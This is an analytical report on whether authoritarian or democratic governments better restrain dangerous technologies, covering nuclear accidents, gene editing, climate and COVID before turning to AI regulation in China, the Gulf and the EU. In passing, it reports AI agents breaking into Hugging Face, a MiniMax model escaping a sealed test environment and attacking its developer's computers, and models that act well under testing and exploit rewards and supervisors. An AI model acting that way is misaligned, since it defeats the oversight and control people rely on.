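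A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986. Officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating the neighbouring town of Pripyat. They told the public nothing until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout, and they let Kyiv's annual parade go ahead on 1 May. Radiation sickness killed 28 workers and firefighters within months. UN agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation.

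The control rods in Chernobyl's reactor, which were supposed to stop the nuclear reaction, could briefly speed it up as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this during tests in Lithuania in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it. At an international meeting in August 1986, Soviet experts were surprisingly frank about the sequence of events but mostly blamed the operators. The government did learn from the disaster, and engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type over the next few years, but a Soviet commission did not acknowledge how much the design had contributed until 1991.

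The two reactors had very different designs, so comparing their accidents is a poor test of the two political systems. Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 make a fairer comparison, because both happened in nuclear weapons programmes. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals. Soviet officials moved about 10,000 people out of the area without telling them the real reason, and the government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989. On 10 October a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The British government announced the fire and poured away milk from nearby farms. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full inquiry report because he feared it would discourage the Americans from sharing nuclear secrets, and the public could not read it until 1988.

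Britain was more honest than the Soviet Union, but military secrecy reduced the difference. Commercial interests can do the same. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres might strike its Fukushima plant, but the company did not build defences against one. A year after a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament publicly blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government.

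### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. His team had edited the embryos of twin girls with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent the girls' father from passing on the virus, so the experiment exposed the twins to unknown risks for very little benefit.

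Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited human embryos since 2003 but set no penalties. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article praising He Jiankui's experiment, then deleted it. After scientists around the world condemned the experiment, the authorities quickly stopped the research. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In March 2021 a change to the criminal law made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

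Several democracies have restricted altering the DNA that children inherit. Germany made this a crime in 1990, 22 years before biologists turned CRISPR into a tool. Canada did the same in 2004, with sentences of up to ten years. The United States has never made it a crime, but since December 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that involve it. Congress has to renew that restriction every year.

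These laws are good evidence that elected politicians can look ahead, although no wealthy industry was fighting them. China punished He Jiankui quickly, but its officials had failed to notice his experiment. The American magazine *MIT Technology Review* broke the story after finding documents in a Chinese register of medical trials. Open societies had failings too, as several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans and had not alerted the public.

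### Asilomar and Tokugawa Japan

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that common gut bacteria might pick up genes from a cancer virus. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments, and to keep the most dangerous experiments on hold. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on their conclusions in 1976.

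As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere respected the pause, though no law required them to. But there were few of them, most depended on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The pause also lasted less than a year. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building Biopreparat.

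The public had little say at Asilomar, but it did in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976 and asked a panel of local residents to study them. After hearing months of evidence, the residents neither panicked nor simply deferred to the experts. They recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed.

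Admirers of strong government sometimes cite Japan as an example of much longer restraint. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, then brought gun-making under central control and licensed gun sales. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin presented this as proof that a country can abandon an advanced weapon.

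Historians of Japan have challenged much of this story. The regional lords kept arsenals, and farmers owned large numbers of guns to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. Samurai had less use for guns mainly because the civil wars had ended. The shoguns did limit the spread of weapons among possible rebels, which helped keep their family in power. They could safely let gun design stagnate because strict limits on foreign contact and a long peace protected them from competition for two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan began buying and copying modern weapons as quickly as it could. A country competing to build superintelligence would not have such a long period without rivals.

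### Climate policy

A few cases cannot show whether one form of government is generally better at restraint. Climate change allows a broader comparison, because almost every country has had to decide how far to limit a profitable technology to protect people elsewhere and in the future.

Earlier research found fairly consistently that liberal democracies have stricter climate policies than comparable autocracies and have done more to reduce emissions, according to Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?* They add that virtually no democracy is doing enough to reach net zero by 2050. To study what happens when a country becomes less democratic, they followed 160 countries from 1991 to 2022 and identified those whose score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy had dropped by at least 0.1. They then estimated how many climate policies each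 of these countries would have had, and how much it would have emitted, without the decline.

Bernauer and Böhmelt found no significant effect on either climate policies or emissions. Their main estimate for policies is imprecise, compatible with anything from about 6 per cent fewer to 12 per cent more. The estimate for emissions is tighter, ranging from a fall of about half a per cent to a rise of 1.5 per cent. They counted the policies that governments adopted, so a president who left climate laws in place but stopped enforcing them would not have affected the count.

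In *Is Democracy the Answer to Intractable Climate Change?*, Chesler, Javeline and colleagues (2023) instead compared countries that became more democratic with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other countries built to resemble each one before the change. Democratisation had no significant effect on emissions either.

These results are compatible with the older finding that democracies do better on average. Elections may take decades to affect power stations and car factories, or democracies may do better because of something else they share, such as wealth. Muhammad Muinul Islam separated a country's long-run level of democracy from short-run changes. Countries with a high long-run level tended to emit less carbon dioxide per person, especially among rich countries, which fits both explanations.

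Autocracies also differ a great deal from one another. Kakenmaster's *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* examined 108 countries under authoritarian rule between 1990 and 2021. Oil and gas money helps a ruler pay for police, bribes and welfare, so Kakenmaster expected rulers with plenty of it to resist cutting emissions unless a legislature or other body could investigate them. Average annual emissions per person fit that expectation.

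| | Strong checks on the ruler | Weak checks on the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Little oil and gas wealth | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Much oil and gas wealth | 7.1 | 14.3 |

Kakenmaster then adjusted for national income, trade and other differences. Where checks on the ruler were very weak, an extra $1,000 of oil and gas income per person was associated with about 0.48 tonnes of additional emissions per person. Where they were strong, the increase was only about 0.13 tonnes. Some of the increase may come from fuel burned in oil production rather than from any decision by a ruler. But the result counts against the idea that freeing a leader from constraints will help the climate. In 2009, for instance, Kuwait's parliament held back the oil industry by forcing the government to cancel contracts for new refineries, though its members were worried about corruption rather than the climate.

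In democracies, fossil fuel companies use lobbying, campaign money and misinformation to influence policy. Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* that fossil fuel interests can capture policy in both autocracies and democracies, sometimes to a very similar degree. If AI becomes as important to a country's income as oil is to Kuwait's, a ruler who depends on that income may be no freer to restrict AI than a senator who depends on the industry's donations.

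China is the best case for authoritarian climate policy, and Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, thinks its advantage lies mostly in making policy rather than carrying it out. A determined leadership can adopt a scientific target without winning over voters or companies, but it then has to find out whether local officials are enforcing it. In democracies, journalists, campaigners and angry residents volunteer much of this information, and Shen compares them to fire alarms. China relies more on patrols, such as its central environmental inspections. In the first wave of these, officials penalised 29,000 businesses, detained 1,527 people and disciplined more than 18,000 government and Party leaders. Shen reports that repeated campaigns reduced cheating on pollution rules. But when China set up a national market in carbon permits, firms hired to check the emissions data helped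 to falsify it.

Even a strong government can find it hard to impose losses on large numbers of people. Wallace (2025) observes in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?* that putting thousands of coal miners out of work is not much easier in China than in India or the United States.

Mittiga concluded in his exchange with Lazar and Wallace that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for either kind of regime, and that corruption and economic development seem to matter more. Bernauer and Böhmelt are more favourable to democracy and call the evidence for its better average record quite robust. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Democracies look better on the number and strictness of their policies than on emissions, which depend heavily on a country's wealth and what it produces. But none of these studies found that autocracies cut emissions more.

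### COVID-19

In the first year of the pandemic, autocracies seemed to be coping better than democracies. China locked down tens of millions of people with almost no notice and built a hospital in Wuhan in about ten days, while Italy and the United States ran short of hospital beds. Official figures showed fewer deaths per person in autocracies, and some researchers thought the difference was real. An article on Transforming Society reported that, in data up to September 2020, the difference remained after they accounted for government transparency, testing and the quality of death records.

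But a government that wants to look successful can define a COVID death very narrowly. Deaths from all causes are harder to hide, so later researchers turned to excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, found that autocracies' apparent advantage probably existed only in the official figures. The gap between excess deaths and reported COVID deaths was larger in autocracies, even after they adjusted for income, age, vaccination and other factors. Turkey stopped publishing its total number of deaths.

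State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies, also mattered. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compared up to 175 countries and found no clear overall relationship between democracy and excess deaths. Among countries with capable governments, however, democracies had fewer excess deaths than autocracies.

Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a more straightforward advantage for democracy in 80 countries in 2020. Lower excess mortality was most closely linked to democratic political culture, which includes public support for democracy. Each extra point for political culture on a ten-point scale was associated with about 327 fewer excess deaths per million people, compared with an average of 923. But only ten of the 80 countries were authoritarian,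 because poor autocracies seldom keep the detailed death records the study needed. The link with culture may also reflect trust between citizens more than elections.

The most thorough study of dishonest figures is Karlinsky and Shayo's *Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (2026). They collected death records from 134 countries for 2020 and 2021. They put the true number of COVID deaths at 12.47 million, whereas governments had reported 5.08 million. They concluded that between 45 and 55 per cent of governments had misreported, and that most of the misreporting was not due to a shortage of tests or doctors. It was worse where institutions and society constrained the government less, and also in countries that held elections during the pandemic. As Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions* notes, they do not claim to have proved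 the cause.

An approaching election gives a government a reason to hide bad news, and only independent courts, legislators, statisticians and journalists make that difficult. If a country keeps its elections but loses those checks, its government could become less honest.

Most of these studies stop before the end of China's pandemic. The government kept deaths very low for almost three years with lockdowns and mass testing, an impressive example of sustained restraint. In December 2022, after street protests, it dropped most of the restrictions within days, although many old people had not had enough doses of vaccine. It reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, but outside researchers have put the toll at between one and two million. China had also handled the start badly, when police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the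 new disease. The state could enforce almost any policy in between, but it had trouble heeding the first warning and had no good plan for lifting the restrictions.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

There are few historical cases, and choosing different ones would give a different impression. The United States, a democracy, is the only state to have used nuclear weapons in war. South Africa's apartheid government, which denied most of its people the vote, built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them all by 1991.

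Statistical studies include far more countries, but researchers have to separate the effects of democracy from those of the things that tend to accompany it. Norway differs from Turkmenistan in wealth, education and the quality of its officials as well as in having elections. Researchers usually adjust for income. But if democracy makes countries richer, as some of the research that von Knebel cites suggests, the adjustment removes part of democracy's effect. Without the adjustment, researchers attribute the effects of wealth to democracy.

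Secrecy also distorts the comparison, mostly in favour of autocracies. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A scholar comparing the superpowers in 1988 might well have concluded that the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons. Zilinskas notes that the official Soviet documents on the offensive programme are still classified. A dictator could also have cancelled a dangerous project without outsiders hearing of it, but rulers have less reason to hide good decisions.

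No earlier technology closely resembles superintelligence. Germ weapons earned no profits, a reactor cannot copy itself, and gene-edited babies gave no country a military advantage. AI brings both money and military power, so the temptation to keep developing it is greater than in any of these cases.

### Willingness, ability and honesty

A government's willingness to restrain a technology seems to depend more on what it would lose than on its regime type. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his military could do without, and China imprisoned He Jiankui, whose gene editing of human embryos was of no use to the state. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs as the threat on its borders faded and white rule ended. Both superpowers built hydrogen bombs because each feared the other would get them first. American and Chinese leaders now have similar reasons to want advanced AI, and these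 cases offer no evidence that abolishing elections would make them want it less.

Autocracies have a modest advantage in imposing restraint once they have decided on it, because they face fewer legal obstacles to locking down a city or jailing a researcher. But New Zealand and Taiwan kept COVID deaths very low in the first two years, so a capable democracy can act firmly when its citizens see the danger. Autocracies are at a disadvantage when enforcement depends on local officials telling the truth. A ban on large AI training runs would need honest reports from data centres, much as China's carbon market needs honest reports from factories.

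The clearest difference is that countries with strong checks on the government were more honest about failure. Democracies concealed the Windscale report, the germ tests over San Francisco and many COVID deaths. But the US Senate could expose the CIA's toxin and Japan's parliament could condemn the country's regulators, while Soviet citizens had to wait for their political system to open up or collapse before they learned what it had hidden. For AI, this honesty matters more than speed, as long as people survive the first serious failure.

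## How authoritarian governments treat AI

China is the only authoritarian state whose companies come close to the leading American AI developers, so it is the best available test of whether unelected rulers restrain the technology. China began regulating AI earlier than the United States, and in far more detail. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* counts dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI. The number of documents matters less than what officials look for when they enforce them.

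### What officials check

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and chief online censor, runs most of the system. Since March 2022, companies have had to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, such as one that chooses the next video a user sees. Companies must describe what the algorithm does and submit their own assessment of its risks.

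Chatbots and image generators face a stricter procedure, which took effect in August 2023. Before offering one to the public, a company has to assess the system's security, submit the results and wait for officials to register the model. The rules require the system's output to reflect core socialist values and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state or break up the country.

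A 2024 standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks, starting with subversion of state power and including discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 questions about these risks and tries at least 1,000 of them on the model. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time and decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Another test limits how often it may refuse harmless questions, including some about China's political system and history, so it cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

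None of the 31 categories covers a model's ability to design a virus, break into a network or copy itself. The pass mark would also be far too low for such dangers. Censors can tolerate a chatbot that gives 100 objectionable answers in 1,000 and correct it later, but nobody should release a model that gives a working recipe for nerve gas that often.

The rules also apply only to services for the public. They exempt companies that build models for research or for their own staff, so a developer could lose control of a system during training without breaking them. The Beyer-Jacobs bill in the US Congress would address this by requiring tests before broad internal use.

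Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. The notices help people recognise forgeries, and the hidden marks help the police trace them.

Chinese officials often skip formal rules and tell companies what to do. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, at a time when Beijing wanted them to use Chinese ones. Companies can also turn off a feature across the whole country at once. During the university entrance exams in June 2025, companies stopped several of the biggest chatbots from answering questions about photographs so that students could not use them to cheat.

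| Measure | What it mainly protects | Value against dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of algorithms | The Party's influence over public opinion, and consumers | Very little |
| Content rules | The Party, and the public from fraud and abuse | Little, because they cover what a model says and not what it can do |
| Labelling | The public and the police | Some, against deception |
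| Security review before launch | The Party and the state | Little now, but officials could add tests for weapons or hacking |
| Informal pressure | Whatever the leadership wants at the time | Potentially decisive |

### Has Beijing ever stopped a dangerous model?

Chinese officials have delayed models for political reasons. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed its first review, that the company had to guess why, and that approval took months. In February 2023 a chatbot called ChatYuan went offline within days of its launch, after users posted its answers on sensitive subjects. It had called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression.

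Industrial policy has caused delays too. According to the *Financial Times*, DeepSeek postponed a model in 2025 because officials had encouraged it to train on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and the training runs kept failing.

The Chinese government is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model because it could help people build weapons or attack networks, or because it could escape human control. Officials may have done so privately, and a company would have little reason to disclose it. But the models Chinese companies have released suggest that any such check is not very demanding. In a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li proudly reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had scored 84.5 on a test of finding weaknesses in software, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhipu published the model's weights anyway, so it can no longer withdraw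 it.

The American government may now be slowing Chinese AI more than the Chinese government is. Chinese companies had been getting round US export controls by renting American chips at data centres in other countries. A US rule issued in November 2026 requires a licence to export chips to a foreign data centre that would rent Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports insiders' estimates that Zhipu's next model could slip from November into 2027, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of that year. The rule is meant to preserve an American lead, but it could delay Chinese development for longer than any safety measure Beijing has announced.

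By December two Chinese companies had become more careful. MiniMax tested its new M4 model and found that it could break published encryption schemes, escape from a sealed test environment and attack the company's own computers. It removed some abilities from the public version and offered them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. DeepSeek published a policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), in the Party-owned *Global Times*, presented both as the companies' own decisions. Officials might have asked for these measures informally, but neither they nor the companies have said so.

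ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* had described two ways the state might take over such decisions. In one, the licensing system quietly expands from checking for politically unacceptable answers to checking for hacking ability too. In the other, companies have to share their most powerful models with ministries and large Chinese firms before releasing them. MiniMax's arrangement is a little like the second, except that the company announced it and chose the terms itself.

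### The minister's list of threats

The article by Chen Yixin that Gardels cites appeared on 13 September 2026 in the internet regulator's journal. As minister of state security, Chen runs China's intelligence service and secret police, so his priorities are probably a better guide to enforcement than a diplomat's speech.

Chen lists six risks, with political security first, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Besides the cyberattacks, espionage and military competition that Gardels mentions, the list includes American technology controls and monopolies, and the use of algorithms to make decisions about governing society. Uncontrollable AI is not a separate category.

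The comparison with Western warnings is easy to overstate, because worrying about hostile people is part of a state security minister's job. Cyberattacks and military misjudgements are also real dangers. But Chen criticised American companies' closed models as a monopoly and praised AI as an international public good, while Chinese companies were giving away models with some of the same hacking abilities he warned about. He did not mention China's own cyber operations.

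Chen also wanted the AI industry to keep expanding under better supervision. In Cowhig's English version of his article, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he called AI a strategic industry, with innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted a system for controlling AI risks set up quickly because technology was outpacing existing laws.

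The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI safety framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

Two months later the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went much further. On 16 November 2026 it published an article under the name Qing Yuan on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. The article said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November.

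*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Other readers have taken it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like "a burst of intelligence." The timing adds to the uncertainty, since the article came out three days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump. A government that wanted to look responsible before a summit could find such an article useful, whether or not its leaders believed all of it.

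The proposed remedies are mild for a threat to human survival, and they do not include slowing AI development. Qing Yuan recommends monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and red lines, but never defines the red lines. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health.

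Earlier articles took the same position. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website accepted that loss of control was a real risk and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance. But it insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer, and it blamed the incident on American reliance on the market. In June, an essay from the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts* had described AI as a tool of production and called panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding.

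Some Chinese experts are more worried. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at the industry ministry, argued in *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper, that developers should not build a powerful system first and rely on guardrails later. Models may behave well because they can tell they are being tested, and those that learn to exploit mistakes in their rewards may go on to exploit their supervisors. Fan wanted safety built into a system like the load-bearing walls of a house. Fang Binxing, an engineer who helped design China's internet censorship, also worries about agents that treat human intervention as an obstacle. According to Guangming Online, Fang told a conference in November that AI may improve itself and use tools but must not approve its own evolution or widen its own permissions.

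Western safety researchers share these concerns. A Chinese official who wanted to understand loss of control would therefore not have to rely on American sources or on Chen's list, although neither Fan nor Fang has the power to stop a training run.

### Chinese companies and self-improvement

Chinese companies are meanwhile planning the kind of system that Qing Yuan warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that leaders of Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but think much less about superintelligence.

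Chinese AI companies took much of their plan for self-improving AI from their American rivals. Recursive self-improvement has become the dominant theory in American laboratories of how to reach human-level AI, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. One contributor to ChinaFile's discussion thinks that Chinese companies began to focus on coding because Anthropic had identified it as the key to self-improvement. If so, they are following American companies in pursuing a dangerous technology that China's leaders have been slow to regulate.

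Zhipu's plan would break Fang's rule if "fully" means that the system trains, tests and replaces itself over many rounds without human approval, but not if engineers inspect each new version and decide whether to continue. This difference is fairly easy to write into law, but China has not yet done so, and the 2023 rules would not require an internal project to be registered.

A shortage of computing power may slow these plans. It also gives companies a reason to pursue them, because a system that found more efficient training methods would help most where chips are scarce.

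### Controls on exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and simplifies the procedure for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

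The draft shows how easily Beijing can create a licensing system for advanced AI when it sees a national interest. The system could also improve safety somewhat if officials used it to stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that was very good at hacking, though the exemptions would weaken that protection. More importantly, the controls would apply only when technology leaves China, so a company could still build a model, however dangerous, and keep it in the country. To prevent loss of control, officials would also need to regulate training.

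### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia face fewer obstacles to restraint than China does. Neither has an elected legislature that could overrule its monarchs, and in both the ruling family controls the main AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the company at the centre of Abu Dhabi's AI plans. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched the state-owned AI company Humain in May 2025 and became its chairman.

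They have used this power to build as much as they can. G42 is developing a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and OpenAI is among its partners. Humain has announced plans for several gigawatts. Both governments see AI as a source of income for when the world buys less oil, and as a way to gain influence over richer and larger countries.

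By the end of 2025 neither had passed a general law on AI, though both had published ethical principles. Both apply harsh speech and cybercrime laws to what people post online. To attract customers, Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, published a draft law in April 2025 that would give up part of its authority over some foreign data centres on its territory by letting them operate under foreign law.

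The Emirates also want AI inside the government. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. No parliament had to approve the decision. Advising is far from ruling, but gradual disempowerment would begin with small steps like this.

The two Gulf states are useful evidence on motive because neither has a large domestic AI industry that could pressure its rulers into choosing rapid growth. The most significant restraint on their AI industries came from the United States, which licenses the export of advanced chips. Under American pressure, G42 cut its ties with Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The episode shows that the United States had leverage over the Gulf states' AI industries, although it used that leverage to protect its technology from China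 rather than to make AI safer for humanity.

### Power, will, information and correction

China has repeatedly shown that it can stop a profitable business. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the government banned Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised chips much as AI does. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had almost half of the world's mining in April 2021 and apparently none in July. By September its share was back to about a fifth, because miners had learned to hide. A large AI training run would be harder to hide than scattered Bitcoin machines, so a similar ban on frontier training would probably work better, at least until training needed fewer chips.

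It is much less certain that the Chinese government is willing to use this power for safety. Its "AI Plus" plan, which Cowhig summarises, aims to spread AI through science, industry, public services and law enforcement. The state may also own part of the industry it regulates. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the national semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead an investment in DeepSeek, which would be its first in a Chinese language-model company. ChinaFile's contributors describe how concern about Anthropic's Mythos led Chinese security firms to explore building similar tools.

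The Party's interest in stability has led to useful restraint in one area, the replacement of workers by AI. A company in Hangzhou employed someone to check the quality of a language model. Because AI could now do much of the work, the company offered the employee a lower-paid job, then dismissed them for refusing it. A court ruled the dismissal illegal. In a similar case in Beijing, arbitrators decided that adopting AI was a company's own choice and not an unavoidable change in circumstances. Rulings like these could slow the replacement of people by machines, which many democracies have barely tried to do. But the AI Plus plan pushes companies and ministries the other way.

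Chinese officials could demand a great deal of information about dangerous models, and the way they handle software flaws suggests what might happen to it. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, found that these reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. If AI companies had to report dangerous abilities in the same way, the government would learn about them early, but the officials who learned first might want to use them. Companies would then have a reason to emphasise a model's power and say less about how hard it was to control.

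Authoritarian governments are weakest at correcting their mistakes. Bequelin notes in *Shooting the Suns* (2026) that Chinese people have gained many personal freedoms since the 1970s, but the authorities still strictly control the media and universities and do not allow independent political organisation. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted an AI law that would protect employees who report safety problems and make companies that retaliate pay at least twelve months' wages. The draft goes further than current American law and has some chance of influencing legislation, since scholars also drafted an early version of the 2021 privacy law. It would help an engineer whose manager hid a failed test from the government, but probably not one who complained about a project the government wanted.

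| | China | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop development | Very strong at home | Strong over local data centres, weak over the American companies that supply them | Much the same as the Emirates |
| Will to use it for safety | Growing concern, but growth and security come first | Little sign so far | Little sign so far |
| Information about the danger | Capable experts and registration of public models, but little independent reporting | Depends heavily on foreign developers | Depends heavily on foreign developers |
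| Correction when wrong | Possible when leaders change their minds, with few ways to force them | Depends on a few ruling families | Depends on the king and crown prince |

### Could Beijing change course quickly?

The optimistic view is that China has already built most of what it would need to guard against dangerous AI. Officials review models before launch, so they could add tests for hacking, biological weapons and resistance to shutdown, and extend the review to systems that companies use internally. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to an article on *Qiushi*'s website, and he could make that an order without persuading a legislature. Chinese leaders may not have seen enough to alarm them. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thinks that Beijing sees AI as a normal technology to export cheaply, but does not doubt that the government could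 change if something much more frightening happened. The government showed how fast it can reverse itself in December 2022, when it suddenly abandoned COVID restrictions.

The pessimistic view is that Beijing has had this power for years and has used it to protect the Party and help Chinese companies grow. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing more immediately fears people using AI to tear society apart. Censorship addresses that fear well, whereas halting self-improving AI would not, and would deprive China of a technology the leadership is counting on for the country's economic future. Party publications that warn about loss of control usually recommend more development under better supervision, and often blame the United States.

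The record so far fits the pessimistic view better. Gardels is right that the Party would fight a machine it recognised as a rival, but the government has not yet required companies to look for such a machine. The government's ability to act quickly is still valuable, and a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory might persuade Xi in a week of something that Congress would take a year to accept. For that to help, the laboratory would have to report the accident honestly, and people would still have to be able to switch the system off.

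## What democratic governments have done about AI

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, although most of the leading developers are American. The European Union, however, has a binding law on the most capable models, three American states have their own laws, and Britain runs one of the world's best public bodies for testing AI. Critics who call democracies slow, short-sighted and captured by industry can find evidence for each charge in this record, but seldom for all three in the same jurisdiction.

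### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft set rules according to how AI was used, with strict ones for areas such as hiring, credit and policing. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating, and Parliament added duties for the models behind chatbots like it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation, after lobbying by European developers such as the French company Mistral, which had a former French minister among its advisers. Negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding duties in December 2023.

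The duties took effect in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

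The EU's AI Act gives regulators the power to block a model, and no American regulator has an equivalent power. But this power is limited because it applies mainly to products, and the Act largely exempts research and development before release. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so a company could keep training a dangerous model in California and not sell it in the EU.

More than five years passed between the proposal and the start of enforcement. China published draft rules for chatbots in April 2023 and put the final version into force four months later, although those rules are mostly about content. Delay matters more for AI than for most technologies because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of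 those rates, an ability that took 10^25 operations when negotiators settled on that threshold would have taken about a nineteenth as many when enforcement began. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it has to do so repeatedly to keep up.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the strict rules on uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those on AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. It proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and because it wanted to make European companies more competitive. In 2026 Parliament and the member governments both backed a delay. People whom a hiring program rejects unfairly will have to wait longer for protection, but the duties for the most capable models went ahead on schedule.

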